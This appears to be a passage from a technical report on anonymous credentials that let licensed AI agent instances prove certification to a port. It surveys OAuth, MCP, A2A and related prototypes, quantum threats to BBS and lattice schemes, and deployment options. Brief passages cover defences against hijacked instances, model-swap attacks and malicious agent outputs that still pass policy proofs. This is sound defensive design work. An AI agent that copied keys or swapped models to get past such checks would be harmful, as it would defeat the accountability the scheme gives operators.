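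Other OAuth fields can identify the instance. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses token exchange to delegate authority to agents. A token exchange request can name both the party that an agent acts for and the agent itself. B could put its own name in the first field, but the second must contain nothing specific to one instance.

OAuth also expects a client identifier, but it is unsettled what that identifier should refer to. A joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the assumptions behind it at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November. Flanagan reports that people have often blurred the identity of a piece of software with that of one running instance, and asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a sub-agent for part of a task. All 10,000 instances would share an identifier for the certified model, whereas an identifier for each instance would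 be another serial number. Flanagan worries that services could use the information agents exchange to establish trust to correlate a person's activities across contexts. The freight firms can avoid this by using one client identifier for the model and relying on the membership proof to show that an instance is licensed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, also uses OAuth for authorisation, but few servers could take part in an OAuth-based deployment today. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

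In A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card that describes it to others. Zhou proposes putting a BBS+ proof in an optional field of the card. But a card published in advance can't contain the port's random number, so anyone could copy the proof and reuse it. An unchanging proof would also identify the instance on every visit. It would be safer for each firm to publish one card that lists support for membership proofs, and for its instances to send a fresh proof with their messages.

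Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, has automated clients sign their web requests with a key that their operator publishes. A firm can use one key for its whole fleet, in which case the port learns the firm's name but not which instance is calling. The signature also gives no evidence of which model is running.

### The nearest systems and prototypes

As of early December 2026, no publicly known deployment lets AI agents prove that they are licensed instances of a certified model without showing an identifier. Several projects have built or designed parts of such a system.

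Zhou's agent certificates use the cryptography closest to this scheme's. An agent can prove that it runs one of several permitted models, or that its trust level is high enough, without revealing the exact model version or its tools. In Zhou's benchmark, a proof took 14.7 milliseconds to make and 13.8 to check, compared with 97 microseconds to check an ordinary signature. At 167 checks a second, the port would need more than two processor cores for these proofs, compared with a sixtieth of a core for ordinary signatures. However, Zhou designed the certificates to protect trade secrets, not to hide which agent is calling. The framework logs interactions along with the agents' identifiers and certificate hashes, so anyone who can read the log can link an agent's deals.

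*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) covers the separate proof of authority that the port needs for a booking. Its prototype proves that a particular plan satisfies a policy without revealing the private attributes that qualify the agent. Over 20 runs, making a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, including the time to start the software. The proof was 805 bytes. The prototype leaves the agent's public identifier visible, so the firms would have to replace it with a membership proof.

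A proof of authority also covers only the request the agent committed to, so the agent may still do something else afterwards. This matters little for a booking, because the port carries it out itself, but it matters more when the agent acts on other systems. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes similar proofs for delegated tasks, warns that a hallucinated or malicious result still yields a valid proof if it conforms to the policy.

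Other designs identify the agent openly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) lets an organisation check a calling agent's model, tools and system prompt against values that the caller's own certificate authority approved. It refuses anonymous callers. In simulated attacks, the full set of defences raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84% and added about 174 microseconds per request. The checks stopped every attempt to swap the model, but the simulation compared values inside a single process, without signed hardware reports.

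Ganesan's design, which nobody has fully built, gives an agent a different hardware-held key for each service. Two services can't link the agent by comparing keys, but each recognises it on every visit. Each signature also includes a counter that must always rise, so a service can detect a copied key when it receives an old value. Making an agent's presentations to the same service unlinkable would remove this simple test for copies.

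The closest system built at national scale is in China. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity layer that hides the person behind an agent. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person belongs to a reference number, and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to that number. To identify the person, a legal authority must compel both institutions to disclose what they know. He and colleagues acknowledge that the cryptography does not prevent a state from compelling disclosure improperly. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026.

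That system would give the freight firms almost the opposite of what they need. The port couldn't tell whom to invoice, but it could recognise an agent by the identifier the agent uses throughout a service. The exception is sub-agents that share their parent's key. Nobody can tell which of them acted, and He and colleagues count this as a limitation. China is also testing a more open approach. Xinhuanet's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that Xiamen became the second city, after Beijing, to try a network that registers agents, verifies their identities and looks up their addresses.

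*VeilFL* (2026) has a structure much like the freight scheme's but is designed for federated learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their data. Participants hold short BBS credentials. The first stage of tracing reveals a handle that links one participant's faults, and the second identifies the participant once the faults reach a threshold. The port could adapt this to ignore one empty slot but trace an instance that leaves three slots empty.

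Instances that create sub-agents would also need a way to pass on part of their licence. In a delegatable credential scheme, a holder can derive a narrower credential for someone else. *PCC* (2026) proposes a post-quantum scheme of this kind and reports that presentations in earlier schemes contain data that grows with the length of the delegation chain. The port could use that length to distinguish sub-agents from their parents.

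### Which components are standards

Only the simplest anonymous components are finished standards. The IETF published Privacy Pass in 2024 with two kinds of single-use token, blind RSA and VOPRF. ARC, credit tokens and BBS are still drafts, and European wallets still rely on ECDSA. A port that must buy software built to a final standard can therefore use ordinary certificates or single-use tokens now. If it chooses BBS, it has to agree with the firms on one version of the draft and budget for a later change.

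### What a quantum computer could break

A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms. An attacker could use one to find k from the issuer's public key, W = h^k, and sign credentials for any software, which would defeat the licence check. The attacker could also find the secret x of one of firm B's instances from its identifier in the register, I = G^x. Non-frameability would then fail too, because an attacker who knew both k and x could sign a credential on x and make bookings that the opener would trace to firm B. Both attacks affect presentations made once such a computer exists, but a court would also have to doubt older presentations that lack an independent timestamp.

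Neither attack reveals which credential produced an old presentation, because the values A′, B′ and D are equally consistent with every credential. The parts added for tracing and counting don't have this protection.

| What the port has stored | What it could learn later |
|---|---|
| A BBS presentation without additions | Nothing new |
| An encrypted identifier for the opener | Which instance made the presentation |
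| Scope pseudonyms | Which tags from different scopes share a secret x |
| Revocation tags | Which presentations used the same handle |

The opener's ciphertexts are the most serious case. The port needs the opener's public key, Z = G^z, to check presentations. With a quantum computer, it could solve one discrete logarithm to get z and decrypt every identifier encrypted under that key. Destroying the opener's shares of z after three months protects against court orders and theft, but not against this attack, which needs only Z. With monthly keys, the port would need just 12 such calculations to decrypt a year of records. Post-quantum encryption of the connection stops eavesdroppers from collecting presentations, but not the port, which receives them.

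The firms can limit the damage by leaving the encrypted identifier out of price enquiries and requiring the port to delete it once the period for complaints has passed, though they can't check that the port does so. Revocation tags are less dangerous if each instance takes a new handle every epoch, because an attacker could then link only ten minutes of activity.

### Lattice-based replacements

The leading replacements rely on the difficulty of finding certain short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their proofs are much larger than BBS proofs. In *Practical Post-Quantum Signatures for Privacy* (2024), Argo, Güneysu and colleagues reported a credential proof of just under 80 kilobytes, compared with 464 bytes for a traceable BBS presentation. If the 10,000 instances made 2.88 million presentations a day, the port would receive about 230 gigabytes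 a day instead of 1.3. A port could handle that volume, but proofs this large are poorly suited to small, frequent messages.

Switching also has a privacy drawback. Compact lattice proofs usually keep their secrets hidden only while a lattice problem remains hard, so a later advance could deanonymize old presentations, which is impossible with plain BBS. An operator mainly worried about exposure in twenty years might therefore keep BBS until forgery becomes a realistic danger, then switch quickly.

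On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that make this more than a theoretical worry, including a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. These lattices have an extra algebraic pattern that makes keys and proofs smaller. Compact credentials generally depend on them, as do the main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For example, when n rises from 256 to 1,024, an attack that needs 2^n steps goes from 2^256 steps to 2^1024, while one that needs n^(log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2, goes only from 2^64 to 2^100. The real attack has far larger exponents. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that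 even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The advantage appears as each structured component of the lattice grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each component's size at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that details such as the size of the random errors strongly affect whether an attack works. Credential schemes use other parameters, so CIRG's estimate can't simply be carried over to them, and their designers need their own estimates.

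CIRG expects the attack to improve. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and make each scheme easy to replace. Ryan tells current users of the standards to do nothing yet, because a hurried change could introduce mistakes.

For credentials, the port could demand both a BBS proof and a lattice proof about the same member. A forger would then have to break both systems, but breaking the privacy of either would be enough to identify the caller. Plain BBS hides the caller unconditionally, so adding it to a lattice scheme doesn't weaken privacy, but adding a lattice proof to BBS creates a new privacy risk. Unstructured lattices are a more cautious choice for the lattice proof, though less efficient. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on them,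 and CIRG regards its other findings as evidence for their security. Proofs built on hash functions avoid lattices but are also large.

BBS may face a nearer threat. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, a British official confirmed that the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it affects the elliptic curves that BBS relies on. Ten-minute epochs would at least let the firms replace every credential quickly, if the instances and the port already have a second scheme installed.

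### Choosing what to deploy

Processor time is a small part of the cost of anonymous credentials. The firms also have to pay for enclaves, independent openers, a security review of the combined scheme and a later switch to a new standard. None of this helps an operator that has only a few instances or whose network addresses identify them. For other operators, the cheapest adequate option depends on whom they have to trust.

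1. **The port accepts each firm's word about what it runs.** One key per firm is enough. The firm should keep the key in a gateway that signs for all its instances, so that a hijacked instance can't copy it and the firm can cut that instance off.
2. **The port wants the certifier's evidence for each instance, and the firm doesn't mind recognition.** Short-lived certificates suffice, and existing workload-identity software can issue them.
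3. **The firm minds recognition by the port but trusts the issuer with its records.** Batches of single-use certificates are enough.
4. **The issuer might share its records with the port, or the firm must prove facts about attributes it wants to hide.** Anonymous credentials with short epochs are worth their cost here, especially if many operators share it.
5. **A single deal can cause a loss that someone must answer for.** The scheme then needs the tracing of a group signature, which an opener can add to the credential. The firms should accept this only if they could tolerate somebody opening the records decades later.

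Firms A, B and C could use more than one of these. A price enquiry commits nobody to anything, so a gateway key is enough. A €40,000 booking with a port that also deals with their rivals justifies a traceable credential if the firms don't trust the issuer to keep its records from the port. If they do trust it, single-use certificates would give them most of the same protection this year, using existing software.
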